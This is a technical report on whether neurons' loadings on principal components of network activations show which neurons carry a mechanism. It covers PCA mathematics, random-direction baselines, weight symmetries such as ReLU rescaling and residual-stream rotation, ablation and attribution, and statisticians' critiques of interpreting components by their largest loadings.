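# Can per-neuron loadings on principal directions show which neurons carry a mechanism?

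## What loadings are and what is inferred from them

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many correlated measurements with a few summary variables that keep as much of the variation as possible. Karl Pearson described it in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it independently in 1933. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks apply it to activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. A layer may produce thousands of activations at once, and a handful of directions often account for much of their variation. Each direction has one coefficient per neuron, called the neuron's loading. The neurons with the largest loadings may be the ones that carry a mechanism in a given network, but inferring this from the loadings requires assumptions that PCA does not test.

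### From a network to a data matrix

A layer's activations on a single input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A neuron (or unit) is one coordinate of that vector.

The vector's contents depend on where the researcher reads it. In the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the network multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, commonly ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain many MLPs and connect them through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and writes to. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out that layers read and write this stream through full matrices, so there is no obvious reason for any single entry to mean anything. "Coordinate"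 is therefore a safer word than "neuron" for an entry of the residual stream.

Recurrent networks have a state that persists from one timestep to the next. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained such a network to find a reward on a virtual track. Its state has 512 neurons and follows the rule

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ),

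where xₜ is the current input and W and V are matrices of network weights.

To run PCA, the researcher stacks activation vectors into a matrix with one row per observation and one column per neuron. Hawes and Nolan used 5,000 timesteps as rows. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) passed a million photographs through an image classifier and kept the activations at one random position in each. Always using the center would have over-represented whatever photographers tend to put there. The choice of observations affects the loadings, because a neuron that hardly varies on the chosen inputs will usually get a small loading, even if it varies widely on others.

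### PCA step by step

Call the matrix X, with n rows and p columns, and subtract from each column its mean. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set out the rest as a search problem. Take a vector a with one entry per neuron, multiply each activation by the matching entry and add up. This gives every row a single number, its score. The variance of the scores is aᵀSa, where S = XᵀX/(n − 1) is the covariance matrix of the neurons. The first principal direction is the vector a that makes this variance as large as possible. Doubling a would quadruple the variance for free, so the search allows only vectors of length one (aᵀa = 1). The solution satisfies

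S a = λ a,

which makes a an eigenvector of S and λ, its eigenvalue, the variance of the scores. The first principal direction belongs to the largest eigenvalue. Each later one solves the same problem among the vectors at right angles to all the earlier ones.

A singular value decomposition of the centred matrix delivers everything at once:

X = U L Aᵀ.

The columns of A are the principal directions a₁, a₂, …. L is a diagonal matrix of singular values ℓₖ in decreasing order, and the columns of U are orthonormal. The scores are Z = XA = UL, and their k-th column has variance λₖ = ℓₖ²/(n − 1). Dividing λₖ by the sum of all the λ's gives the share of variance that direction k explains. Keeping only the first q columns of Z and A gives X ≈ Z_q A_qᵀ, the rank-q approximation with the smallest squared error.

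The entry aⱼₖ, for neuron j and direction k, has two roles. It is a component weight when it multiplies neuron j's activation to compute the score, and a loading when it multiplies the score to reconstruct neuron j's activation. The weight and the loading are equal in ordinary PCA but differ in sparse PCA, a family of variants that force many entries to exactly zero.

The overall sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, because −a is a principal direction whenever a is. Only the sizes and relative signs of the entries are meaningful. Jolliffe notes in *Principal Component Analysis* that when two eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in their shared plane is equally valid, so the loadings of individual neurons are then arbitrary too.

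A principal direction also doesn't have to match anything the network computes. Dey and colleagues built an artificial bank of 28 image filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, and looked for those three properties in the output of several methods. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis, which does not require its directions to be perpendicular, recovered all three. The test is modest because the researchers identified the properties by eye from generated images, but they knew in advance which properties a method should find.

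### Three numbers called "loading"

Authors use the word for three related quantities:

- the entry aⱼₖ of the unit-length eigenvector
- that entry times the square root of the eigenvalue, √λₖ aⱼₖ
- the correlation between neuron j and the k-th score, √λₖ aⱼₖ / sⱼ, where sⱼ is the neuron's standard deviation

Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before PCA makes sⱼ = 1, so the last two coincide, but PCA then generally finds different directions than it would on the unstandardised data. Jolliffe reports that some authors reserve "loading" for one normalisation and "coefficient" for another, but he treats the words as synonyms.

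Different definitions of a loading can give very different values. Suppose neuron A has a standard deviation of 20, neuron B has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8. The first principal direction is then about (0.997, 0.080). Multiplying by the square root of the eigenvalue gives entries of 20.0 and 1.61. Dividing those by each neuron's standard deviation gives the neurons' correlations with the component, 1.00 and 0.80. Neuron B looks negligible by its unit-vector entry but closely involved by its correlation. The square root of the eigenvalue scales every entry equally, so it cannot change the ranking of neurons within a direction, but dividing by each neuron's own standard deviation can. From here on, "loading" means the unit-vector entry unless stated otherwise.

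### Measuring concentration

The squared entries of a unit vector add up to one, so each can serve as a neuron's share of the direction. A direction is concentrated if a few neurons hold most of the total. The usual summary is the participation ratio,

PR = 1 / (a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + … + aₚ⁴),

where a₁ to aₚ are now the entries of a single direction. It comes from physics, and students of financial markets use it too: *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* applies its inverse to count the stocks that take a significant part in an eigenvector. If p neurons share a direction equally, the participation ratio is p. If one neuron holds all of it, the ratio is 1.

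Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. It is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. Two four-neuron directions show how the measures behave:

| Direction | Squared entries | Participation ratio | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 each | 4 | 1 |
| (0.866, −0.289, −0.289, −0.289) | 0.75, then 0.083 three times | 1.71 | 2.33 |

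The entries of both vectors average zero, so kurtosis equals p divided by the participation ratio. This relation can fail when the mean is not zero. For example, if all four entries are +0.5, the participation ratio is still 4, but kurtosis is undefined because the entries have no variance.

Comparing the kurtosis of loadings with that of a Gaussian makes sense only for wide layers, because a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 and a set of four numbers can reach at most 2.33. In a wide layer, the entries of a random direction behave like draws from a Gaussian. *An analysis of Cross-correlations in South African Market data* derives from this that the expected sum of their fourth powers is 3/p, where p is the number of entries. The participation ratio of a random direction is therefore close to p/3, which is a useful baseline. In a layer of 512 neurons it is about 171, so a direction with a participation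 ratio of 171 is no more concentrated than a random one.

Kurtosis is also computed on quantities other than loadings. Elhage and colleagues compute it across the coordinates of the activation vector for one token (a word or piece of a word) and average over many tokens. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, by He, Noci and colleagues, computes it across the overall activation sizes of the neurons. Both versions detect coordinates with unusually large values, but they don't measure how many neurons share a principal direction.

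### What it means to carry a mechanism

In this report, a neuron carries a mechanism if changing the neuron changes the network's behaviour in the way the proposed explanation predicts. Damaging enough of almost any network makes it perform worse, so a drop in performance alone does not show that a neuron carries the mechanism.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a group of neurons that seemed to prompt the model to name a capital on questions about state capitals. One neuron in the group stood out, and the researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In a majority of the examples, they could flip the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). This is the expected failure if the neuron helps turn a state into its capital, since the model gets stuck at the intermediate step.

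Ablation, the crudest way to change a neuron, replaces its activation with zero or with its average. The choice matters when comparing ablation with PCA. A neuron with a large constant activation has no variance, so its loading is zero on every direction with nonzero variance. Replacing its activation with zero may badly disrupt the output, even though replacing it with the average changes nothing.

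Ablation can also test whether a group of neurons is necessary and whether it is sufficient. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) defines a group as necessary if ablating it substantially changes the model's next-token predictions. A group is sufficient if the predictions largely survive ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers. After "an", one group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Keeping those six and four "always on" neurons largely preserved the prediction.

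Ablating neurons one at a time is slow in a large model, and researchers often estimate the effect instead. Attribution usually multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that neuron:

attributionⱼ = (hⱼ − hⱼ*) × ∂y/∂hⱼ.

Here y is the output and hⱼ* is the value an ablation would substitute for hⱼ. One backward pass gives the estimate for every neuron, but the estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with hⱼ.

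Gradient-based attribution and single-neuron ablation can both miss neurons that back each other up. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, and both neurons are at 1. A small change in either neuron leaves the output at 1, so both attributions are zero. Ablating either neuron alone also leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. A variant called integrated gradients, which Hawes and Nolan used to measure how neurons respond to speed, averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual values. Here it would attribute half the output to each neuron.

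### The inference and its three claims

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) provides an example of this reasoning. The researchers ran PCA on feed-forward (MLP) activations and kept the principal directions whose scores differed between semantic roles, such as the agent of a sentence. From each direction they took the five neurons with the largest absolute loadings, up to 20 per layer, and called them role-selective. They then tested these neurons by intervention. Without such a test, inferring from a large loading that a neuron carries the mechanism combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

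One claim is that the direction is concentrated on few neurons. This claim concerns only the direction and the data used to compute it. The participation ratio can test it, provided there is a baseline such as p/3 and the result holds on new inputs. A ranking cannot, because a top-five rule returns five neurons from any direction, including one with equal loadings on every neuron.

Another inference is that the neuron axes are special. Any direction is perfectly concentrated if the direction itself is chosen as an axis, so concentration on neurons is interesting only if the neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. An MLP's hidden layer has an architectural reason to have a privileged basis, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream mostly lacks such a reason, and a network can often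 compute the same function with its activations written in other axes. Evidence on this claim comes from comparing a trained network with rotated copies of itself, and from changing the training to see whether the special axes disappear.

"Rotation" has two meanings in this literature. A coordinate rotation changes the axes used to describe the activations, so each axis becomes a mixture of neurons instead of a single neuron. A component rotation changes the axes within the subspace of retained principal directions, which changes the neurons' loadings but not the neurons themselves.

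The remaining claim, that neurons with high loadings produce the behaviour, is causal. PCA uses only activations and ignores the weights leading out of each neuron. A neuron's activation could therefore vary more than any other and have the largest loading in the layer, even if the neuron connects to nothing downstream. A neuron whose activation varies little could also determine the output if its outgoing weights are strong. Only intervention can show which case holds, and attribution mainly helps to choose where to intervene.

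In the semantic-role study, the researchers set the weights of the chosen neurons to zero and then trained the model further before evaluating it, so the remaining neurons could compensate. This measures how well the model performs without the chosen neurons after retraining, which may differ a good deal from how much it relied on them before. A more direct test is to ablate the high-loading neurons in the finished network and compare the damage with that from ablating equally many neurons chosen at random or by some other score. Hawes and Nolan ran such comparisons on their recurrent network and found that loadings alone did not identify the influential neurons.

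## What rotation and rescaling leave undetermined

Networks with identical outputs can have different activations, and therefore different loadings. Suppose PCA on some layer gives neuron 12 the largest loading on the first principal direction. If a researcher can edit the weights so that neuron 40 ranks first instead, without changing the output on any input, then the original ranking depended partly on which of several equivalent sets of weights the network happened to have. Layers vary a lot in how much they allow such edits. Some allow almost none, while the value vectors inside an attention head can be changed so freely that their loadings can be anything.

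### How a change can cancel out

Take a hidden layer and the layer that reads it:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁),  y = W₂h + b₂,

where σ is the activation function, applied to each neuron separately. Suppose that multiplying the inputs of σ by a matrix A has the same effect as multiplying its outputs by a matrix B, so that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Then a researcher can replace W₁ and b₁ by AW₁ and Ab₁, and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹. The hidden activations become Bh, the next layer undoes the change, and y stays the same. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which matrices qualify for several activation functions.

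Without an activation function, the next layer can undo any invertible matrix applied to a layer's outputs. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of a two-layer linear network, where the second layer can undo any rotation of the first layer's outputs, so a single neuron could represent any feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. Multiplying the embeddings by a random invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse changes every coordinate but leaves the model's function unchanged.

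If the activations h become Bh, their covariance matrix S becomes BSBᵀ. When B is a rotation, the eigenvalues stay the same and each principal direction a becomes Ba. PCA then finds the same directions in new axes, but the loadings change, and usually their participation ratio does too. When B stretches some axes more than others, the eigenvalues also change, and PCA finds different directions.

### What each kind of layer allows

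Every hidden layer allows reordering, which just moves each loading along with its neuron. The table lists what else is possible.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves outputs identical | Effect on loadings in ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU hidden layer | Multiply any neuron by a positive constant | Any neuron that varies can come first |
| Gated MLP | Multiply the linear branch of any neuron by a nonzero constant | Any neuron that varies can come first |
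| GELU hidden layer | Reordering only | None beyond relabelling |
| tanh hidden layer | Flip the sign of any neuron | Signs change, sizes do not |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | Rotate the whole stream | Same directions and variances, different loadings |
| Value vectors inside an attention head | Apply any invertible map | Loadings and variances can take any values |

**ReLU.** For positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. A negative factor doesn't work, because the neuron would then output zero on the wrong inputs, and neither does mixing two neurons. Godfrey and colleagues prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes of this kind that work, and that these are exactly the matrices that map the set of positive neuron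 axes onto itself. A ReLU layer therefore singles out the neuron axes but leaves the scale of each axis free, so its loadings can be largely arbitrary even though the axes are special.

**Gated MLPs.** Many current language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u. Both g and u are linear functions of the input, and SiLU is a smooth activation function. Multiplying u by a constant c multiplies the activation by c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c keeps the neuron's contribution to the output the same (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). Because the activation is linear in u, c can be negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's loading. Rescaling g can't be cancelled this way because SiLU is nonlinear.

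GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, equal to z times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For large positive z it is almost equal to z, so multiplying the input by α would have to multiply the output by α too. The probability would then have to be the same at αz as at z, which is true for every z only if α = 1. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists GELU among the functions that allow no rescaling.

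Some exceptions involve several neurons at once. Since GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, flipping the sign of a neuron's input changes its output only by a linear term, which other neurons in the layer can cancel (*Expand-and-Cluster*, 2023). Redundant neurons allow more changes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) includes neurons that duplicate each other and neurons whose effects cancel. In the simplest case, a neuron with outgoing weights of zero can have any incoming weights, and hence any variance and almost any loading. "Reordering only" is therefore right for a GELU layer without such arrangements, but wide networks may well contain some.

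Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights and bias, and of its outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). No other rescaling works, because tanh levels off at −1 and 1. Rescaling therefore can't change the sizes of the loadings, but it can change their relative signs, so two neurons whose loadings have the same sign can have loadings of opposite sign in an equivalent network.

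**The residual stream.** RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in recent language models, divides the stream by the root-mean-square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation doesn't affect the division because it preserves the length of every vector. *ARO* (2026) describes the full procedure, which rotates every matrix that touches the stream together. The gains interfere with this because they act on each coordinate separately, but multiplying them into the matrices that read the stream fixes the problem without changing the function the model computes.

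If the gains stay where they are, the only rotations that leave the model's outputs unchanged are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, as long as no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer. Sweeney (2026) proves this in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, and found no such pair in the five public models checked. Older transformers often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. In those models, flipping individual signs changes the outputs, so the only permitted changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. Sweeney confirmed both rules numerically. Permitted changes moved the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013, while individual sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by about 106.

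Rescaling single coordinates of the stream is not allowed in either case, because stretching one coordinate changes the length of the vector by an amount that depends on the input, and no fixed matrix can undo that. Elhage and colleagues (2023) argued that any full-rank linear map of the residual stream could be undone elsewhere, but their argument ignores the normalisation. Multiplying the whole stream by a single constant is harmless and does not change the loadings.

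**Value vectors.** A transformer's attention head moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average of vectors called values, one per token, and multiplying the result by an output matrix. Because averaging is linear, multiplying every value by an invertible matrix R also multiplies the average by R, and including R⁻¹ in the output matrix cancels this. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that we can identify only the product of the value and output matrices from what attention computes. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that heads that share one set of values must also share R.

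This is enough to give the values any covariance matrix. If S is their covariance (assumed invertible) and T is the desired covariance, then R = S^(−1/2) T^(1/2) turns S into RᵀSR = T. Two heads that do the same thing can therefore have different first principal directions, one lying on coordinate 7 and the other spread evenly over all the coordinates. A loading on a single value coordinate gives no information about the head's function.

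In the hidden layer of an MLP, by contrast, the next matrix could undo a rotation of the activations, but *GaugeQuant* points out that the earlier weights cannot fully absorb it because the activation function comes between them. Analysts may still describe the activations in rotated axes, but those axes would not be the neurons of an ordinary MLP.

The changes in the table are always available, and particular networks can have more. For ReLU networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer has an open region of parameter space where the function determines all the network weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. The function can vary in as many independent ways as there are parameters, minus one for the scale of each hidden neuron. They also construct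 networks that have further redundancy even though no neuron can be removed.

### Rescaling two neurons

The problem appears with just two uncorrelated ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 has a variance of 1 and neuron 2 has a variance of 4, so the first principal direction is (0, 1), which is neuron 2 alone. Multiplying neuron 1's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 raises its variance to 9, so the first direction becomes (1, 0), which is neuron 1 alone. The table shows values for neuron 1 on an input where its activation was originally 2 and its outgoing weight to the output was 0.6.

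| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of neuron 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Variance of neuron 2 | 4 | 4 |
| First principal direction | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Variance it explains | 80% | 69% |
| Activation of neuron 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient of the output for neuron 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Activation × gradient | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Drop in output after setting neuron 1 to zero | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Rescaling one neuron has the same effect with any number of neurons, correlated or not. As the factor on neuron j grows, the neuron's variance grows with the square of the factor and its covariances only in proportion to the factor, so the first principal direction approaches the axis of neuron j and that direction's participation ratio approaches 1. Rescaling can therefore both concentrate the loadings and determine which neuron they concentrate on.

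If neuron 1 has by far the largest scale, rescaling the other neurons can also rank them in any order, provided that each has nonzero correlation with neuron 1. The loading of any other neuron k on the first direction is then roughly Sₖ₁/S₁₁, its covariance with neuron 1 divided by the variance of neuron 1. This ratio is proportional to the scale of neuron k. Kim proves a similar theorem for rankings by the size of parameter gradients.

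PCA scores, like loadings, can change without any change in the function the network computes. Theiss and colleagues study the matrix of similarities between a layer's responses to different inputs, which, after centring, determines the PCA scores. Each neuron adds its own term to this matrix, and rescaling in a ReLU network can give the terms any positive weighting. Using small networks that solve XOR (report whether exactly one of two inputs is on), they constructed wider networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

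### Does training settle the scale?

A network's outputs do not fix the scale of a ReLU neuron, but training may. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the network weights, prefers some scales to others. Let u be the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector, bias included, and v the length of its outgoing one. After rescaling by c, the penalty is

c²u² + v²/c²,

which is smallest when c² = v/u. The incoming and outgoing lengths are then equal. The neuron's variance becomes uv times the variance it would have with incoming weights of length one, and uv is also the strength of its contribution to the next layer. Theiss and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole one-hidden-layer networks: under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights weights each feature by its contribution to the function.

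That is the best argument for taking raw variances seriously, and there is some evidence that real models aren't far from balance. Kim found that balancing the paired matrices inside attention in eight public models took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. But this result covers only attention, and individual MLP neurons could be much less balanced. Some popular tools also change the scale on purpose. Kim lists compression methods that even out the weights of adjacent layers, shift scale from activations into weights, or rotate the internal activations before deleting part of them. The same model downloaded from two places could therefore have quite different loadings.

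### Attribution and ablation

The last two rows of the worked example are unchanged for a simple reason. Multiplying a neuron by c multiplies both its activation and its ablation value by c, and divides the gradient by c:

(chⱼ − chⱼ*) × (1/c)(∂y/∂hⱼ) = (hⱼ − hⱼ*) × ∂y/∂hⱼ.

Rescaling also leaves the effect of ablation unchanged, because the outgoing weights shrink by the same factor as the activation grows. This holds when the neuron is set to zero, to its mean, or to its activation on another input, since these values scale with the neuron. It does not hold for a fixed nonzero value such as 5, which has a larger effect in one network than in its rescaled copy. The gradient alone also changes under rescaling, as the table shows.

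Kim tested how rescaling affects the ranking of attention heads, in 66 comparisons on text classifiers. In each comparison, Kim rescaled paired matrices without changing any prediction, then ranked the heads again. The top three heads stayed the same every time when ranked by ablation, but when ranked by the size of the parameter gradients, a median of one of the original three stayed in the top three.

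Rotation, however, can change how activation times gradient divides credit among coordinates. Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, with activations (2, 0) and gradient (1, 0). The first coordinate gets a credit of 2 and the second gets 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the activations become (1.41, −1.41) and the gradient becomes (0.71, −0.71), so each coordinate gets a credit of 1. The total is still 2 because rotation preserves dot products. If the output is linear in the stream, zeroing the first coordinate removes this whole contribution in the original network and half of it in the rotated one.

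Sweeney proves that reordering and sign flips are the only rotations that always turn an edit of single coordinates into another such edit. In four language models, the ten coordinates with the highest activation times gradient before such a change did not overlap with the top ten after it, but the two sets matched completely once Sweeney translated the coordinate numbers. No such translation exists after a general rotation. The ambiguity is worse for value vectors. Kim shows that when a network uses two matrices only through their product, deleting one of the shared coordinates can change that product by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on which equivalent pair the network stores.

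Intervening on single units solves the scale problem in ReLU and gated layers, but it does not make individual residual-stream or value coordinates meaningful.

### Covariance or correlation

An old remedy for arbitrary units is to standardise the neurons, so that PCA uses their correlation matrix instead of their covariance matrix. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by c also multiplies its standard deviation by c, so the factor cancels and every rescaled version of a network gets the same loadings.

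In the worked example, both neurons have a variance of 1 after standardisation, and their correlation is 0. Every direction therefore explains the same variance, so there is no first principal direction to interpret, and the original answer came entirely from the units.

Standardising also gives nearly silent neurons the same weight as the others. For example, suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and two have a standard deviation of 0.01. The two quiet neurons have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the loud one. In covariance PCA, the first direction is almost entirely the loud neuron and captures practically all the variance. Correlation PCA has eigenvalues of 1.9, 1 and 0.1, and its first direction is (0, 0.71, 0.71), so the loud neuron has a loading of zero. This is a bad result if the quiet neurons only reflect numerical noise, but it may be a good one if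 they have large outgoing weights, and we can't tell which is the case from the activations. Neurons that never fire have a standard deviation of zero, so they can't be standardised and have to be left out.

A possible compromise is to multiply each neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. The arbitrary scaling factor cancels here too, and a weakly active neuron counts only in proportion to what it contributes to the next layer. This still doesn't show whether anything downstream uses that contribution.

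Correlation PCA is a worse choice in a rotated residual stream because its results depend on the choice of axes. If two uncorrelated coordinates again have variances 1 and 4, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both variances 2.5, with a covariance of 1.5. Covariance PCA still gives eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and the same two directions, expressed in the new axes. Correlation PCA gave no preferred direction before the rotation. After it, the correlation is 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the first direction is split equally between the coordinates.

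Covariance PCA is thus the better default where activations can be rotated, as in the residual stream. The case for correlation PCA is stronger where neurons can be rescaled, as in ReLU and gated layers, if the analyst first deals with neurons that have very low variance. The scale of a GELU neuron is not arbitrary in the same way, but a neuron with large variance can still have small outgoing weights.

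### What a random direction looks like

An arbitrary rotation can spread a direction over the coordinates, so the natural comparison is a random direction, whose participation ratio is about p/3. To get a more precise figure, we can divide p independent standard Gaussian numbers, g₁ to gₚ, by the length r of the vector they form. As Elhage and colleagues explain, this gives a random direction because independent Gaussians with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

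The expected participation ratio follows from the fourth powers. Each entry is aⱼ = gⱼ/r, and the length r is independent of the direction, so the average of gⱼ⁴ equals the average of r⁴ times the average of aⱼ⁴. For a Gaussian the average of gⱼ⁴ is 3, and the average of r⁴ is p(p + 2). The average of aⱼ⁴ is therefore 3/(p(p + 2)), and summing over p entries gives 3/(p + 2). Its reciprocal,

(p + 2)/3,

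is the typical participation ratio. Multiplying the sum of fourth powers by p gives a kurtosis of 3p/(p + 2), which is 2.99 for p = 512.

The largest entry's share of the squared length can be estimated from Gaussian draws. Among 512 draws, the one farthest from zero typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations away. Its square is about 10.3, and dividing by 512 gives 2 per cent. Among 4,096 draws, the farthest is at about 3.76 standard deviations, which gives 0.35 per cent.

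| | p = 512 | p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 171 | 1,366 |
| Typical spread (one standard deviation) | 12 | 35 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | about 3 | about 3 |
| Largest squared entry | 2% | 0.35% |
| Average squared entry | 0.2% | 0.024% |

A bar chart of sorted loadings would show a few neurons standing out even if the direction were random. For a random direction in a layer of 512 neurons, the top neuron has about ten times the average share of the squared length, and the top five together hold about 8 per cent, against 1 per cent for five neurons picked at random.

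### Why beating this baseline is not enough

A participation ratio far below (p + 2)/3 shows that a direction lines up with the neuron axes better than a random one would, but not that the high-loading neurons are related to each other or to a mechanism.

Suppose that 512 neurons are independent and have 512 different variances. Their covariance matrix is diagonal, so every principal direction is a single neuron, and PCA only sorts the neurons by variance. For each direction, the participation ratio is 1, the kurtosis of the entries is about 510 and the largest squared entry is 100 per cent. Each direction differs from the random baseline by as much as any direction could, even though the neurons share no mechanism.

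If the same independent neurons have equal variances, no direction explains more variance than another in the population, so chance correlations determine the principal directions in a finite sample. With 5,000 observations and variances of 1 and 4, chance correlation typically mixes a loading of only about 0.01 from one neuron into the other's direction. With variances of 1 and 1.01, it can mix them in almost any proportion. A whole layer of equal-variance neurons therefore gives directions that look random, with participation ratios near 171. In a ReLU layer, rescaling alone can make the variances distinct or equal, so the same function can have perfectly concentrated directions or thoroughly scattered ones.

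A real shared mechanism may even raise the participation ratio. If one signal drives all 512 neurons equally, the first principal direction has equal loadings everywhere and a participation ratio of 512, three times the random value, so a search for low participation ratios would miss this mechanism.

A fairer comparison shuffles each neuron's activations separately across observations, which preserves each neuron's variance but destroys the relations between neurons. If the first direction is just as concentrated after shuffling, unequal variances are enough to explain the concentration. Shared activity should instead raise the first eigenvalue well above its shuffled value, often with a less concentrated direction. This control still depends on the neurons' scales, so rescaling the network can change its result in a ReLU or gated layer.

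## Why statisticians distrust the reading of loadings

Loadings can still mislead even when the network and the scale of every neuron are fixed. Statisticians have applied PCA to exam scores, soil samples and weather records for decades, and most of their objections to interpreting a component by its largest loadings apply to any data, including activations.

### Ignoring the small loadings

Analysts usually interpret a component by ignoring the variables with small loadings and then looking for something the remaining variables have in common. One old rule keeps every variable whose loading is at least 70 per cent of the largest, and taking the top five neurons is the same kind of selection. Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe criticised this kind of selection in 1995, and Jolliffe repeats their main example in *Principal Component Analysis*.

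The data are the yearly spending of groups of French families on seven kinds of food. In the second component, bread has a loading of 0.58, vegetables 0.41 and milk 0.63, and none of the other four exceeds 0.24 in size. The component therefore looks like an average of spending on those three foods, but the sum of their three terms in the component has a correlation of only 0.766 with it. Regressing the component on the same three variables raises the correlation to 0.964, with coefficients of 0.55 for bread, 0.73 for milk and −0.27 for vegetables, whose sign is now negative.

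In the third component, bread has the second-largest loading, 0.40. The best approximation of the component from the four variables whose loadings have absolute values of at least 0.34 gives bread a coefficient of −0.06. Leaving bread out lowers the approximation's correlation with the component only from 0.979 to 0.975.

Three correlated neurons are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose that neuron 3 always equals twice the difference between the other two, h₃ = 2(h₁ − h₂), and that the second principal direction is (0.74, 0.56, 0.37). The 70 per cent rule drops neuron 3 and keeps the others, both with positive signs. Substituting for h₃ gives the exact score:

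0.74h₁ + 0.56h₂ + 0.37 × 2(h₁ − h₂) = 1.49h₁ − 0.19h₂.

The coefficient of neuron 2 changed sign because neuron 3 contained a large negative copy of neuron 2. If the first two eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the approximations compare as follows.

| Approximation to the second score | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2, with their loadings | 0.80 |
| Neuron 1 alone | 0.99 |
| Neurons 1 and 2, with regression coefficients | 1.00 |

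Adding the neuron with the second-largest loading made the approximation worse. In general, if K is the set of kept neurons and D the set of dropped ones, the best coefficients for the kept neurons are

b = a_K + S_KK⁻¹ S_KD a_D,

where S_KK is the covariance matrix of the kept neurons and S_KD holds their covariances with the dropped ones. The second term is the part of the dropped neurons that the kept neurons can predict. It disappears if the two groups are uncorrelated, but in a wide layer it can be large even when every dropped loading is tiny, because there are hundreds of them.

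Ranking variables by their correlation with the component does not solve this. Cadima (1992), in *Topics in descriptive Principal Component Analysis*, reanalysed 20 soil samples that the statistician Maurice Kendall had used to teach PCA. Kendall read the second component as clay, which has a loading of 0.945 on it but a correlation of only 0.677. Clay is more strongly correlated with the first component (0.735), where its loading is just 0.294. Adding silt to clay raises the correlation with the second component to 0.9992, although silt's own correlation with it is only −0.09. Adding organic matter, which looks like the better choice with a correlation of −0.51, raises it only to 0.690. Silt helps because it is correlated with clay and varies much more, so subtracting a small multiple of silt from clay removes most of the variation they share.

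The loadings are more misleading for the third component. Organic matter alone has a correlation of 0.838 with the component. Adding the two variables with the next-largest loadings, clay and acidity, lowers the correlation to 0.792. Replacing acidity with silt raises it to 0.995, even though silt has the smallest loading of the four variables and almost no correlation with the component.

Cadima and Jolliffe instead regress the component on subsets of variables and choose the subset that reproduces it best. Merola and Chen (2016), in *Projection sparse principal component analysis*, turned this idea into a method for large datasets. They prove that the better a subset predicts a principal component, the more variance a sparse component built on that subset is guaranteed to explain. They also note that variables with large loadings are often highly correlated, so a list of the top few may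 largely repeat the same information.

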